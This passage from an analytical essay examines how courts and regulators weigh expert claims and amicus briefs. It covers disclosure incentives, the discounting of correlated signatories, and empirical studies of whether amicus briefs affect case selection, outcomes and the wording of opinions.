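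Under these conditions, hearing from more parties can leave a regulator worse informed. A party with favourable information expects others to reveal some of it anyway, so it has less reason to bear the cost of disclosing it. If hiding information costs money instead, as when a law punishes companies for concealing incidents, adding parties makes each one disclose more.

Even published test results can be selective. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models an experimenter who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run more in private and report only the ones they like. When the audience is unsure how many extra experiments were possible, and the experimenter could benefit from choosing among them, the experimenter persuades less well than if they could bind themselves to the announced one. So an honest developer could also benefit from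 a public register of its tests, which could show that it left nothing out.

Many of the most important claims about AI are forecasts. A trade association may say that a licensing duty would drive developers abroad, and a safety organisation may say that models will soon help amateurs make dangerous pathogens. Nobody can verify either claim before the decision. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that cheap talk conveys less as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. Suppose a scientist known to favour strict rules reports a moderate hazard to an official who prefers light ones. The official assumes the scientist is exaggerating and discounts the report. Expecting this, the scientist has a reason to exaggerate, so the official can no longer learn from a moderate report. Strong evidence from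 either side of a dispute can be lost this way.

The two sides also differ in how well they can search for evidence. Developers can run as many tests on their own models as they can pay for, while a small non-profit may be able to afford only a few on the public version. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument works less well when one partisan is much weaker, because the stronger side's omissions go unnoticed. An official who knows about the imbalance can follow Shin and hold silence against the party that probably has the data, but not against a group that never had access.

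Another remedy is to give both sides equal space. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models an institution that divides its attention between two opposed advocates, each with a separate pool of checkable findings. In one of its examples, advocates with equal opportunities to speak say different amounts, but the decision still approaches the correct one. So an official need not worry merely because one side said less. However, the model assumes that both advocates have evidence to choose from, and extra space does not help a group without any.

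### What forty signatures are worth

A long list of experts adds less support to a claim if the experts would make the same mistakes. A judge who cannot check the claim may still see the list as a substitute for checking it.

Suppose *n* experts each estimate how often a model reproduces passages from books, and their errors are of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance 1/*n* as large as one expert's. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of one expert's. The group is then as good as a smaller number of fully independent experts:

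effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Signers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 400 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 |

If the correlation between signers' judgments is 0.5, forty signers count as about two independent experts, and another 360 add almost nothing. If the correlation is 0.1, forty signers count as about eight. For a correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent experts cannot exceed 1/*r*, however long the list is.

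Adding signers who would make different mistakes helps much more than adding signers from the same field. If twenty signers come from one research tradition and twenty from another, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between the groups, the forty are equivalent to nearly four independent signers. A brief signed by machine learning researchers and librarians could therefore be more informative than one with more signatures, all from machine learning researchers.

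The correlation *r* is between the experts' errors, so it can be low even when they all agree. People who reached the same answer from separate evidence should count for a lot, and those who share teachers, data sets or employers should count for less. Nobody can measure *r* for a particular brief, so the formula is more useful for judging whether a list deserves much weight than for calculating an exact weight.

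A signature is also weaker evidence than an estimate, because a signer may barely have read the brief. Each of forty signers has less reason to check a footnote if the other thirty-nine might have done so. If none of them checked, they have all endorsed any errors in the draft, and their signatures are no better evidence than the drafter's opinion alone.

A judge or regulator can learn little about how strongly organisations feel from the number of names on a brief. Kearney and Merrill counted briefs rather than the organisations on them, partly because each brief costs roughly the same to produce. If forty business groups share the cost of ten briefs, they may care less about the case than forty groups that each pay for their own.

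### How the signers were found

The formula treats the signers as if someone had picked them without knowing their views, but organisers ask people who are likely to agree.

If forty researchers in a field of 10,000 sign a brief, their signatures show that at least 0.4% of the field agrees, but the true share could be anything from there up to 100%. If 4% of the field agrees, the organiser has 400 sympathisers and needs one in ten of them to sign. If 80% agrees, one in 200 is enough. A competent organiser can collect forty names in either case, and so can the other side, so the list barely helps a judge tell a fringe view from a consensus.

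The more experts sign a brief, the higher the minimum share of the field that agrees with it. If 6,000 experts in a field of 10,000 signed, at least 60% would agree, however selectively the signatories were recruited. But an ordinary brief has too few signatories, relative to the size of the field, for this minimum to matter.

How a brief's signatories were selected matters less when the judge can follow its argument unaided. Forty names add little to such an argument, but their selection doesn't weaken it either. Selection is a problem when the brief offers the signatures as proof that experts agree on something.

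### What would make a joint statement informative

A judge or regulator would learn much more from a survey of the field than from a list of supporters. Suppose a polling organisation picks 400 of the 10,000 researchers at random, 240 reply, and 144 of those agree with the statement. If everyone who did not reply disagrees, support in the sample is 36%. If they all agree, it is 76%. Sampling error widens this range by about five points at each end. The range is wide, but the forty signatures were consistent with any level of support from 0.4% to 100%. The wording of a survey question can favour one side, so the rival parties should ideally agree on it beforehand.

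Coalitions could also report dissent. A judge would learn more if a coalition disclosed, for example, that it had approached 120 people, that 40 had signed its brief and that 30 had objected to a particular section. Neither the Supreme Court's Rule 37 nor the revised Rule 29 requires this, and advocates have an obvious reason not to volunteer it. A court or agency could ask for it when inviting submissions.

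Signers who speak against their own interest are more persuasive because the usual reason to discount them doesn't apply. Employees of rival companies did something like this when they backed Anthropic against the Pentagon, although they might have feared similar treatment themselves. A small concession is weaker evidence. *Strategic Argumentation* cites an advertisement for the database program dBase IV that admitted it cost more and handled errors less well than its competitors. Biased experts also reveal some unfavourable facts, so a concession in a brief may be meant to win trust for the rest of it. The main test is whether the signers would lose something if the judge agreed with them.

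Requiring the signers of a brief to disclose their interests could reduce the evidence a court or regulator receives. In the model in Onuchic's *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2022), a seller earns more on some goods than on others, and discloses information about quality partly to steer buyers towards the profitable ones. If the seller has to reveal the profits, steering stops working and the seller may disclose less about quality, which can leave the buyer worse off. By analogy, a company that had to state its stake in a question might decide not to submit its evidence. That risk has to be weighed against the benefit of spotting paid support, and the model doesn't show how often either occurs with briefs.

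Judges and regulators can use an expert's track record when the same expert advises them repeatedly. In *A Theory of Advocates*, a planner makes a series of decisions with help from a biased advocate. After each decision, the planner learns how accurate the advice was, which gives the advocate less reason to distort it. Regulators hear repeatedly from the same trade associations and could keep a record of their accuracy, especially on forecasts. If an association predicted that a state safety law would drive developers away, officials can check a few years later whether any left. Most amici at the Supreme Court file only once, so the justices have little record of their accuracy.

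## Whether amicus briefs change which cases are heard and who wins

Outsiders can file amicus briefs at two stages of a Supreme Court case. They can first file on whether the justices should hear the case, after the side that lost in the lower court asks them to. If the Court agrees, they can file again on which side should win. The Court accepts petitions with amicus briefs several times more often than petitions without them. Among the cases it decides, the differences in win rates between sides with and without amicus support are smaller and less consistent. At both stages, it is hard to tell how much of the difference the briefs caused.

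### Getting a case heard

The Supreme Court turned away about 96% of petitions in the decades that Kearney and Merrill studied. In *Organized Interests and Agenda Setting in the Supreme Court*, Caldeira and Wright (1988) argued that amicus briefs help the justices choose cases by signalling which ones affect people beyond the two parties, since groups pay for briefs only in cases that matter to them. If that is right, a brief asking the Court to refuse a case should also make the Court more likely to take it, because it sends the same signal.

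Caldeira and Wright tested whether amicus briefs affect which cases the US Supreme Court hears, using all 1,906 paid petitions for review in the 1982 term. The Court granted 145 of them. Outsiders had filed at least one brief on 148 petitions, and the Court granted 36% of these, compared with 5% of the rest. Second, third and fourth briefs in favour improved a petition's chances further. The pattern held when they allowed for other influences, such as whether lower courts had disagreed about the legal question.

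Briefs opposing review also raised the chance of review, though by less than supporting briefs did. Caldeira and Wright concluded that the justices respond to the presence of a brief more than to its arguments. On that view, a company that wants the Court to leave a favourable ruling alone should ask its allies not to file briefs.

Another possible explanation is that opposing briefs appear mostly on petitions that the justices were already likely to accept. Nearly all petitions fail without opposition, so a group has little reason to pay for an opposing brief unless the petition seems likely to succeed. Controlling for disagreement among the lower courts removes part of this problem, but a lawyer who reads the petition can see signs of likely success that a data set doesn't record. The evidence is also thin, since only 40 petitions drew an opposing brief.

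The gap was still there in 2014, when the Court granted 12.25% of paid petitions with amicus support and 2.02% of those without, according to figures in Above the Law. In *Friends with benefits*, Schoenherr and Black (2019) repeated the 1988 analysis with more data and better measures, and confirmed that the Court considers a case's significance when it chooses what to hear. This supports half of Caldeira and Wright's argument, but leaves open whether the justices would have noticed the same significance without the briefs.

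Larsen and Devins describe how specialist lawyers now ask other specialists to file briefs supporting their petitions. A brief at this stage may therefore reflect the connections of the petitioner's lawyer as well as outside interest in the case. A well-connected lawyer probably also writes better petitions and takes more promising cases.

Even a small causal effect at this stage would be valuable to a petitioner. If briefs caused only a fifth of the 31-point gap in the 1982 figures, a brief would raise a petition's chance of review from 5% to about 11%. If petitioners win 60% of the cases the Court hears, their overall chance of winning would then rise from 3% to nearly 7%. A brief that instead added two points to the petitioner's chance of winning if the Court took the case would raise the overall chance by only a tenth of a point, because the Court would probably not take it.

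Amicus briefs may also affect which cases are brought to the Supreme Court. In *Interested in the Law*, a dissertation on the federal courts of appeals, Black (2018) found that the losing side was more likely to petition the Court if amici had taken part in the appeal. Outside support may encourage the loser to continue, or amici may choose cases that were already likely to be taken further.

### How supported sides can win more when briefs do nothing

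Amicus briefs can look effective when they are not, because groups may back parties that were already likely to win. A hypothetical set of cases shows how large this selection effect can be.

Suppose we follow one side in each of 1,000 cases. In half of them that side has a strong case and wins 70% of the time. In the other half it has a weak case and wins 40%. Outsiders can tell the difference, so they file a supporting brief in 60% of the strong cases but only 20% of the weak ones. The briefs have no effect on the judges.

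| | Strong cases | Weak cases | All cases | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a brief | 300, of which 210 won | 100, of which 40 won | 400, of which 250 won | 62.5% |
| Without a brief | 200, of which 140 won | 400, of which 160 won | 600, of which 300 won | 50% |

Sides with a brief win 12.5 percentage points more often, but the briefs cause none of the difference. A researcher who could sort the cases perfectly by strength would see this, because strong cases win 70% of the time with or without a brief.

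In practice, researchers have only rough measures of a case's strength, such as the kinds of party involved and the politics of the judges. Suppose these measures sort 80% of cases correctly. Among the cases labelled strong, sides with a brief still win 68% of the time and sides without one win 60%. Among those labelled weak, the figures are 53% and 43%. Sorting cases by these measures therefore removes only about a third of the false effect.

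Which sides groups choose to support can also hide a real effect. If groups mainly supported sides that were already losing, those sides would do worse than unsupported ones even if each brief helped a little. So a study that finds no difference doesn't prove that briefs have no effect.

### One or two briefs against none

Early studies disagreed about whether amicus briefs affect who wins. Kearney and Merrill review a 1971 dissertation by Steven Puro, who found that amici backed the winning side 55% of the time between 1920 and 1966. Puro did not claim that the briefs were responsible. The Court leaned liberal for much of that time, and liberal groups filed more often.

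The political scientists Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan compared 132 pairs of cases from 1967 to 1987, matched by term, kinds of party and issue. In one case of each pair, interest groups supported only one party, and in the other neither party had support. The supported parties won no more often than their counterparts in the unsupported cases. However, the issues were matched only by thirteen broad categories, such as labour disputes, so a party's case could be strong in one and its counterpart's weak in the other.

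Kearney and Merrill's data cover 6,141 cases from 1946 to 1995. Their benchmark was the 60% win rate of petitioners in cases where nobody filed an amicus brief. Petitioners supported by amici did less than one percentage point better. When amici supported the respondent, the petitioner's win rate was about seven percentage points lower.

They also tested whether one-sided support sways the justices, as Justice Scalia had suggested in *Jaffee v. Redmond*. *Jaffee* had fourteen briefs on one side and none on the other, and no other case in fifty years matched that, so they looked at cases with one, two, or at least three briefs on one side and none on the other. The table shows the change in the petitioner's win rate from the benchmark, in percentage points.

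| Briefs filed | All such cases | Cases without the Solicitor General |
|---|---|---|
| One for the petitioner | +7 | +7 |
| Two for the petitioner | +11 | +19 |
| Three or more for the petitioner | −1 | +9 |
| One for the respondent | −4 | −15 |
| Two for the respondent | −10 | −24 |
| Three or more for the respondent | −4 | 0 |

The right-hand column leaves out every case in which the Solicitor General represented a party or filed as an amicus. It shows larger effects for one or two briefs, but some of its rows contain only 40 to 60 cases.

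The advantage of having more briefs shrinks at three, whereas justices who simply favoured the side with more briefs would favour a side with five more than a side with two. Kearney and Merrill suggest that cases with one or two briefs are often technical disputes about a statute, in which the justices can learn something new from a good brief. Cases with many briefs tend to be prominent, and the justices' own convictions may matter more in them. Kearney and Merrill also think the justices are more likely to ignore repetition than to punish it.

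These differences may not come from the briefs of ordinary groups. In a second analysis, Kearney and Merrill counted briefs from the Solicitor General, the ACLU, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the states separately. The imbalances among the remaining filers were no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them. When two of these briefs supported the petitioner and none supported the other side, the best estimate was that the petitioner's odds of winning (wins divided by losses) rose by a third, with a margin of error from a 20% fall to more than a doubling.

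Their controls also do little to correct for selection, because the analysis records who took part in each case but doesn't measure how strong either side's position was or how closely the justices' politics matched it. The pattern in the invented docket could therefore explain much of the result in the table.

One finding is harder to explain by selection. Briefs supporting respondents were associated with larger gains than briefs supporting petitioners in almost every comparison. A petitioner usually needs a skilled lawyer to persuade the Court to take the case, while a respondent may still have the lawyer who won in the lower court and has never appeared before the justices. An outside brief would add more to the weaker arguments. If that explains the difference, the justices learned something useful from the amici.

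### When both sides recruit

Kearney and Merrill found that, in cases with two or more amicus briefs, the most common difference in the number of briefs supporting each side was zero. They compare this to an arms race, in which an organisation's general counsel may doubt that a brief will help but file one anyway for fear that the Court will cite a rival's brief instead.

A balance like this could hide a great deal of influence. Suppose historians supporting one side file a brief on how states regulated abortion in the nineteenth century, and historians supporting the other side file one in response. The justices then know more, but each side's chance of winning may be the same as before. If only one side had filed, its brief might have changed the result. When both sides are well organised, studies of win rates therefore can't show whether briefs leave the Court better informed.

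It has become harder to compare Supreme Court cases that have amicus briefs with cases that don't, because few cases now attract none, and those few are probably unusual in other ways. Mann and Fronk (2022), in *Assessing the Influence of Amici on Supreme Court Decision Making*, collected 4,500 amicus filings in 386 cases from the 2013 to 2018 terms.

### The Solicitor General

The Solicitor General has by far the best record of any amicus. Kearney and Merrill found that petitioners' win rate was almost 17 percentage points above the benchmark in the 578 cases where the office supported them, and nearly 26 points below it in the 296 cases where the office supported the respondent. The ACLU's support was associated with a gain of about six points for petitioners but had no reliable effect for respondents. Support from the AFL-CIO and the states was mainly associated with gains for respondents.

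The Solicitor General's success does not seem to depend on having political allies on the Court. Jeffrey Segal, a political scientist whose work Kearney and Merrill review, found that the office supported the winning side about 75% of the time between the 1952 and 1982 terms. The rate stayed high as the justices changed, for both liberal and conservative positions.

The justices credit the Solicitor General's office's reputation for stating the law accurately. But unlike a party's lawyer, who has to argue for the client, the Solicitor General can study a case and then decide which side to support. Kearney and Merrill note that regular filers may build up credibility by backing the side they expect to win. The Court often invites the office to file, and the office then has to take part but can usually still choose its side. If the government's lawyers are good at recognising the stronger legal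 position, the side they choose will win more often even if their brief persuades nobody.

Experience may also be part of the explanation. Kevin McGuire, who studies the Supreme Court bar, attributes nearly all of the office's success to its lawyers having appeared before the Court more often than their opponents. Kearney and Merrill looked for a similar advantage among private amici in cases with one brief on each side. The side whose amicus had the more experienced lawyer did eight to ten points better than expected, but there were only 120 such cases and the result was not statistically significant.

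### More information or more supporters

A coalition can put all its member groups on one brief or spread them over several. In *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services*, a 1989 abortion case, the side defending abortion rights put 335 organisations on 31 briefs, while its opponents put 85 organisations on 47.

In *Friends of the Court* (2004), the political scientist Paul Collins tested whether parties win more often when more briefs support them or when more organisations sign those briefs. If justices use briefs to gauge how many people a ruling will affect, the number of organisations should matter. If they use them for arguments and evidence, the number of briefs should matter more, since an extra cosigner adds no new argument. Collins analysed 4,836 disputes from the 1953 to 1985 terms, estimating the petitioner's chance of winning from the number of briefs and organisations on each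 side. He controlled for the parties' resources, whether the Court's politics matched the petitioner's position, the Solicitor General's briefs, how the case reached the Court and whether lower courts had disagreed.

The number of organisations made no detectable difference, while the number of briefs made a small one.

| Briefs for the petitioner | Briefs for the respondent | Petitioner's estimated chance of winning |
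|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 73.6% |
| 3 | 0 | 77.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 69.4% |
| 0 | 3 | 64.6% |
| 12 | 9 | 74.8% |
| 9 | 12 | 61.7% |

By comparison, a Court whose politics matched the petitioner's position raised the petitioner's chance by ten points, and the Solicitor General's support raised it by nearly fifteen.

Collins's model gives every additional brief on a side the same weight, and it gives respondents' briefs slightly more weight than petitioners', so adding equal numbers to both sides always favours the respondent. This is why a petitioner's lead of three is worth less at twelve to nine than at three to none. Collins instead reads the last rows as a sign that briefs become repetitive, but repetition would also reduce the value of a respondent's lead of three, which is worth more at twelve to nine than at three to none.

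His conclusion about cosigners is more useful to coalition organisers. Once he accounted for the number of briefs, having more cosigners was not associated with winning more often. He accepts, however, that the justices might treat the number of briefs as a sign of how much money and effort groups were willing to spend, so briefs could still work as a show of support. He did not measure what the briefs contained.

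Collins is also unusual in testing whether groups tend to support the side already likely to win. He ran his model without the amicus briefs to predict the winner of each case, then compared how many briefs supported each side. The averages were nearly the same, at 0.619 briefs for predicted winners and 0.615 for predicted losers. Among cases with at least one brief, they were 1.51 and 1.50. He infers that groups either don't try to pick winners or aren't good at it.

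However, the test depends on how well the model predicts winners. Collins's model was right 67% of the time, even with the amicus briefs included, while guessing the petitioner every time would have been right 65% of the time. The model was therefore poor at identifying strong cases. In the invented docket, a researcher who labelled cases almost at random would also find equal numbers of briefs for predicted winners and losers, even though the outsiders were choosing strong cases three times as often as weak ones. Collins has shown that groups do not select on the few things his model measures, but a lawyer deciding whether to file has also read the lower court's opinion and the relevant precedents, and could choose cases on that basis.

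### Which groups sign

Counting briefs gives one from an obscure association the same weight as one from the ACLU. *Quality Over Quantity* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt, 2013) examines whether the justices do too. Its example is *Knox v. SEIU* (2012), a dispute over fees a union charged non-members. The union had two supporting briefs and the non-members had one, from the Pacific Legal Foundation and two other conservative or libertarian groups. These groups asked the Court to go further than the non-members had asked, and five justices did.

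They measured a group's standing by its place in the network of groups that sign briefs together. Each group's score depends on the scores of the groups it has cosigned with, so a connection to a well-connected group counts for more. In symbols, the score *x* of group *i* satisfies

λ*x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if groups *i* and *j* have cosigned a brief and 0 if they have not, and λ is a constant for the whole network. They calculated the scores separately for each decade and gave each side of a case the score of its best-connected supporter. They then modelled how individual justices voted between 1946 and 2001, allowing for the justice's politics, the parties' resources, the Solicitor General's position and the direction of the lower court's ruling.

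The standing of the groups made no detectable difference when the liberal side had at least three more briefs than the conservative side. It did make a difference in the other cases, most of which were fairly balanced. In those cases, a large increase (two standard deviations) in the standing of the conservative side's best-connected supporter lowered the chance of a liberal vote by about three percentage points. The same increase on the liberal side raised it by about one point.

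The average for liberal groups combines opposite reactions from liberal and conservative justices. When the standing of the liberal side's supporter rose from its lowest to its highest value, a fairly liberal justice's chance of voting for that side rose from 74% to 83%, while a fairly conservative justice's chance fell from 46% to 39%. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues suggest that conservative justices treat a prominent liberal group's support as a sign of which side to vote against, which would mean that the group's identity influenced them more than its arguments did. They did not find the same backlash against conservative groups among liberal justices.

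The scores for standing may reflect which industries were involved in disputes in a given decade as much as which groups the justices trusted. The list of the best-connected groups of the 1950s includes the perfume and cosmetics companies Caron, Chanel and Charles of the Ritz, all with identical scores, and five railway companies share the top score in the 1930s. A single brief with many cosigners would produce this pattern. The ACLU's score fell from 0.182 in the 1980s to 0.016 in the 1990s, although its reputation with the justices can hardly have fallen that far.

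Prominent groups also choose their cases, and the controls do not measure the strength of the legal arguments. Picking strong cases does not easily explain the backlash, since it should help groups with every justice. But the backlash could arise if prominent liberal groups concentrate on the most divisive cases, in which conservative justices were already least likely to side with them.

*Friends You Can Trust* also concludes that a brief's effect depends on how the group's politics relate to the justice's. It found no association between many other kinds of amicus participation and the justices' votes, and treats this as evidence against selection, because if groups simply backed winners, most kinds of participation should be associated with winning. This is a reasonable test of crude selection, but it works less well if selection differs from group to group. For example, a group might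 file on the side it usually opposes only when the law plainly favours that side, which would make its briefs look especially persuasive.

### Federal appeals courts and state courts

Many cases outside the Supreme Court still have no amicus brief, which makes it easier to compare cases with and without one. Black studied 2,880 cases from the twelve regional courts of appeals between 2003 and 2010, and amici took part in 8% of them. He estimated the chance that the appellant, the side that lost in the trial court, would win, accounting for the kinds of party, whether a criminal defendant was appealing, and how closely the judges' politics matched the lower court's ruling.

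The estimated effects are much larger than Collins's. An appellant had about a 30% chance of winning if nobody filed an amicus brief. One brief for the opponent cut this to 16%, and a second cut it to 8%. Each brief for the appellant added six or seven percentage points. An appellant with three more briefs than the opponent had an estimated 57% chance, and one with five more had about 75%.

Black also found that briefs from well-known national groups and from ordinary groups helped respondents by about the same amount, while no kind of amicus reliably helped appellants. He concludes that the amount of information matters more than who provides it, which fits Collins's results better than those of Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues.

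The largest estimates, for leads of three or five briefs, should be treated with caution because they rest on very few cases. About a third of the cases with amici had only one participating group. Routine appeals also rarely attract outside interest and usually fail, so an appellant with a brief is likely to have a more serious case than one without. This cannot explain why briefs for respondents lowered the appellant's chances, since those cases were presumably serious too. That effect could have arisen if groups backed respondents mainly when the lower court's ruling was clearly right.

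Black's check for selection does not rule out the possibility that groups choose to support likely winners. He points out that appellants and respondents received similar numbers of briefs on average, although respondents usually win, and infers that groups weren't looking for winners. But groups could look for winners and still support equal numbers of appellants and respondents, by choosing those with strong cases on each side.

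Judges may also differ in how they respond. Collins and Martinek's *Judges and Friends* found that briefs influenced moderate and conservative judges on the federal courts of appeals but not liberal ones. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues, citing an earlier version of this work, add that the conservative judges responded to briefs from both political sides. It is not clear why this differs from the backlash among conservative justices at the Supreme Court.

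State courts have received less attention. Kearney and Merrill describe a study by Songer and Ashlyn Kuersten of the supreme courts of Georgia, North Carolina and South Carolina from 1983 to 1990. Amicus support was associated with an increase of up to 30% in a party's success. Part of the study used the same matched-pair approach that had found no effect at the US Supreme Court, and Songer and Kuersten did not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that state judges hear from fewer outsiders, so each brief is more likely to contain something new.

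Bunting and Stein (2024) collected business-law amicus briefs from 2005 to 2022 in the state courts of California, Delaware, Nevada, New York and Texas. They gathered the briefs by hand because these courts had no searchable records of them. Lobbying groups, which they define as trade associations and public interest advocates, filed 67% of the briefs, and trade associations filed nearly three-quarters of those. The US Chamber of Commerce filed 77, more than twice as many as any other group.

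The side that a lobbying group supported won 55.9% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the side that other filers supported. Bunting and Stein report that the difference was statistically significant in a regression. The raw gap of 6.4 points is less decisive, because the margin of error for groups of 594 and 299 is about seven points either way. Comparing two kinds of filer also can't show whether a brief from either helps. A national association can choose among hundreds of disputes, while a company or professor may file only in the one that affects them, so the association could win more often just by choosing cases its side was already likely to win.

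### What a better test would need

All of these studies compare cases in which outsiders chose to file with cases in which they didn't. In a more convincing test, some parties would have amicus support and others wouldn't, for reasons unrelated to the strength of their cases. The Supreme Court's near-ban on private amici in the early 1950s came close to providing such a test, but the Court gained several new justices around the time it relaxed the policy, so comparing results before and after would mix the effects of the two changes.

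An experiment would be possible at the petition stage. Law school clinics and public interest firms receive more requests for help than they can accept, so they could list the petitions they would be willing to support and choose among them by lottery. If a brief raised the chance of review from 5% to 11%, an experiment with about 320 petitions in each group would probably detect the increase.

The same method would not work for testing whether briefs affect who wins. If a brief adds two percentage points to a side's chance of winning, as Collins's estimates suggest, a reliable test would need about 9,000 cases with a brief and 9,000 without. The Supreme Court heard argument in 6,141 cases in the fifty years that Kearney and Merrill studied.

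## How a brief's words and facts get into a judicial opinion

As *Miranda* suggests, a brief can shape a court's reasoning without changing which side wins. Researchers have looked for this influence by interviewing the law clerks who handle the briefs and by comparing the wording of briefs and opinions.

### Who reads the briefs

Supreme Court justices employ law clerks, mostly recent graduates, to help prepare cases and draft opinions. For *Best Friends?* (2004), Lynch interviewed 70 former clerks who had served between 1966 and 2001. They relied mainly on the parties' briefs and turned to amicus briefs for whatever the parties had left out. Although 83% at least skimmed every amicus brief, most briefs were only skimmed. After six months in the job, one clerk could judge a brief in sixty seconds. Clerks checked the table of contents and the summary of the argument for anything new, and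 one judged quality by the typeface, because experienced filers used the same few printers. The justices read fewer amicus briefs than their clerks did, often only those the clerks picked out.

Most of the clerks (56%) found amicus briefs most helpful in technical cases, such as tax, patent or pension cases. Another 23% mentioned cases in which a party had a poor lawyer. Constitutional cases attract the most briefs, yet 14% of the clerks volunteered that briefs helped least there, while 7% found them helpful. Several clerks wanted to know how an industry works or what a ruling would do to it, and said that the justices needed no help with legal analysis.

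AI copyright cases are technical, but they are also prominent enough to attract many briefs. If the clerks are right, a clear account of how developers train a model would get a careful reading, but a tenth brief on the meaning of fair use would not.

Lynch also asked whether the clerks always read certain filers' briefs more carefully.

| Filer | Clerks who named it |
|---|---|
| Solicitor General | 70% |
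| ACLU | 33% |
| States and local governments | 21% |
| Professional associations, such as the American Medical Association | 16% |
| NAACP | 11% |
| AFL-CIO | 7% |
| US Chamber of Commerce | 7% |
| No filer in particular | 13% |

Clerks for the conservative justices Scalia and Thomas were among those who named the ACLU as a group whose briefs got their attention. Lynch attributes this to clerks and justices looking for the best argument on the opposing side. The states' briefs were often poor but got attention because the Court takes the states' interests seriously.

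A prominent academic's name on a brief would lead 88% of the clerks to look at it more closely, at least at first, and a well-known Supreme Court lawyer's name had the same effect. The clerks trusted specialists writing in their own field more than long lists of professors. One clerk dismissed many professors' briefs as a "vanity project", and Fallon makes a similar complaint about scholars who sign too readily.

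About 90% of the clerks wanted groups to combine their briefs, mostly to reduce repetitive reading. But when Lynch described a single brief from five or six organisations, only 30% said the number of groups alone would make them look more closely, and half said it would not. Similarly, Collins found that having more cosigners was not associated with winning more often. By contrast, 86% of the clerks would look more closely at a brief filed jointly by usual opponents, though some said they would read it mainly out of curiosity. One clerk suggested a joint brief from content owners and manufacturers in a copyright case. In an AI case, publishers and a developer might file together.

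These interviews show how much attention clerks gave to amicus briefs, but not how much influence the briefs had. Lynch found the clerks through referrals and searches, so they are not a random sample, and some had since gone into appellate practice, where they may have written amicus briefs themselves. The last of the clerks left the Court more than twenty years ago. Amici now file several times as many briefs per case as they did in the early 1990s, so each brief probably gets less time.

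### Counting borrowed words

Collins, Corley and Hamner (2015), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, compared each of 229 majority opinions from the terms that began in 2002 to 2004 with the amicus briefs in its case, 2,016 in all. They used plagiarism-detection software that recorded any matching run of at least six words, allowed for slight editing, and skipped case citations.

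On average, 2.7% of an opinion's words matched a given amicus brief, which is about 300 words in an average opinion of some 11,000. Earlier studies using the same method found 9.8% for the parties' briefs and 4.3% for the lower courts' opinions. About a fifth of the amicus briefs had no matching words, while 35% of one opinion matched a brief from the federal government.

They then estimated which features of a brief were associated with more overlap. The percentages below are changes from a typical brief, whose matching words make up 1.8% of the opinion. For features measured on a scale, the change is for a one-standard-deviation increase, a fairly large difference between briefs.

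| Feature of the brief or case | Change in overlap |
|---|---|
| The Solicitor General filed it | +135% |
| The brief is longer | +37% |
| It repeats more of the supported party's brief | +30% |
| A prominent private group from Lynch's interviews filed it | +24% |
| It is written with clearer reasoning | +13% |
| A state filed it | +13% |
| It has shorter sentences | +6% |
| It is closer to the opinion writer's politics | +4% |
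| More amici filed in the case | −19% |
| The justices spoke more at oral argument, a sign of an important case | −31% |

The result for politics was weaker than the others and could more easily have arisen by chance. The declines in crowded and important cases match the clerks' accounts.

A brief and an opinion can share words because both quoted the same source, so overlap alone doesn't show that the justice borrowed from the brief. If an opinion of average length quotes 300 words of a statute, it will overlap by 2.7%, the average in the study, with every brief that quotes the same passage, even if the justice copied it directly from the statute and never read the briefs.

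Amicus briefs that repeated more of the supported party's brief overlapped more with the opinion, although the clerks told Lynch that repeating a party's arguments was the surest way to lose their attention. Collins, Corley and Hamner suggest that justices find a claim more credible when they meet it several times, as psychologists have found with other people. But the overlap could also appear without anyone being persuaded, if a party, its amici and the justice all quote the same statute and precedents.

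They argue that if shared phrasing were merely the natural way to describe a legal issue, far fewer than a fifth of briefs would have no overlap, and the overlap would not vary so regularly with the filer and the quality of the brief. Neither argument settles the matter, because a brief and an opinion may overlap by quoting the same sources. A brief on a statute's meaning matches a good deal, while one about a ruling's effect on hospitals may quote no statute and match nothing. The Solicitor General's briefs are often about a statute's meaning, so shared sources would also produce regular differences between filers.

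Measuring overlap also misses influence that leaves no matching words. An ACLU brief helped persuade the Court to adopt a new standard for judging sex discrimination in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), and a justice could adopt such an idea in entirely different words. A better test would count only shared phrases that do not appear in a statute, a precedent, a party's brief or a lower court's opinion. The method is most reliable when the opinion credits the brief. In a 2003 case about who counts as an employee, the Court quoted the government's brief almost word for word and named the agency behind it.

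### Facts that nobody tested

Parties prove the facts of their own dispute through documents and through witnesses whom the other side can cross-examine. A judge may also need a general fact about the world, such as how often released prisoners reoffend or how language models store text. American evidence rules leave judges largely free to find such facts for themselves, and amici supply many of them. These claims, called amicus facts here, have not been tested by evidence or cross-examination.

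Larsen (2014), in *The Trouble with Amicus Facts*, studied cases in which justices cited an amicus for a statement of fact. She found that justices cited the brief itself as the authority, instead of the study or data behind it, and that the parties did not adequately check the claims. She objects to "eleventh-hour, untested, advocacy-motivated claims of factual expertise". *Dodgy Data From Amicus Briefs Influencing The Supreme Court* (Today's General Counsel, 2014) counts 124 factual citations between 2008 and 2013. The evidence behind some recent briefs consisted of blog posts, emails, or studies the filer had conducted or paid for. Liptak (2014), who covered the Court for *The New York Times*, thought some of the claims would be unacceptable in a high school research paper.

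For example, *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) concerned background checks on contract scientists at the space agency. Justice Alito's majority opinion relied on an amicus brief for the claim that more than 88% of US companies check their workers' backgrounds. The brief gave no source for the number, and Larsen could not tell where it came from.

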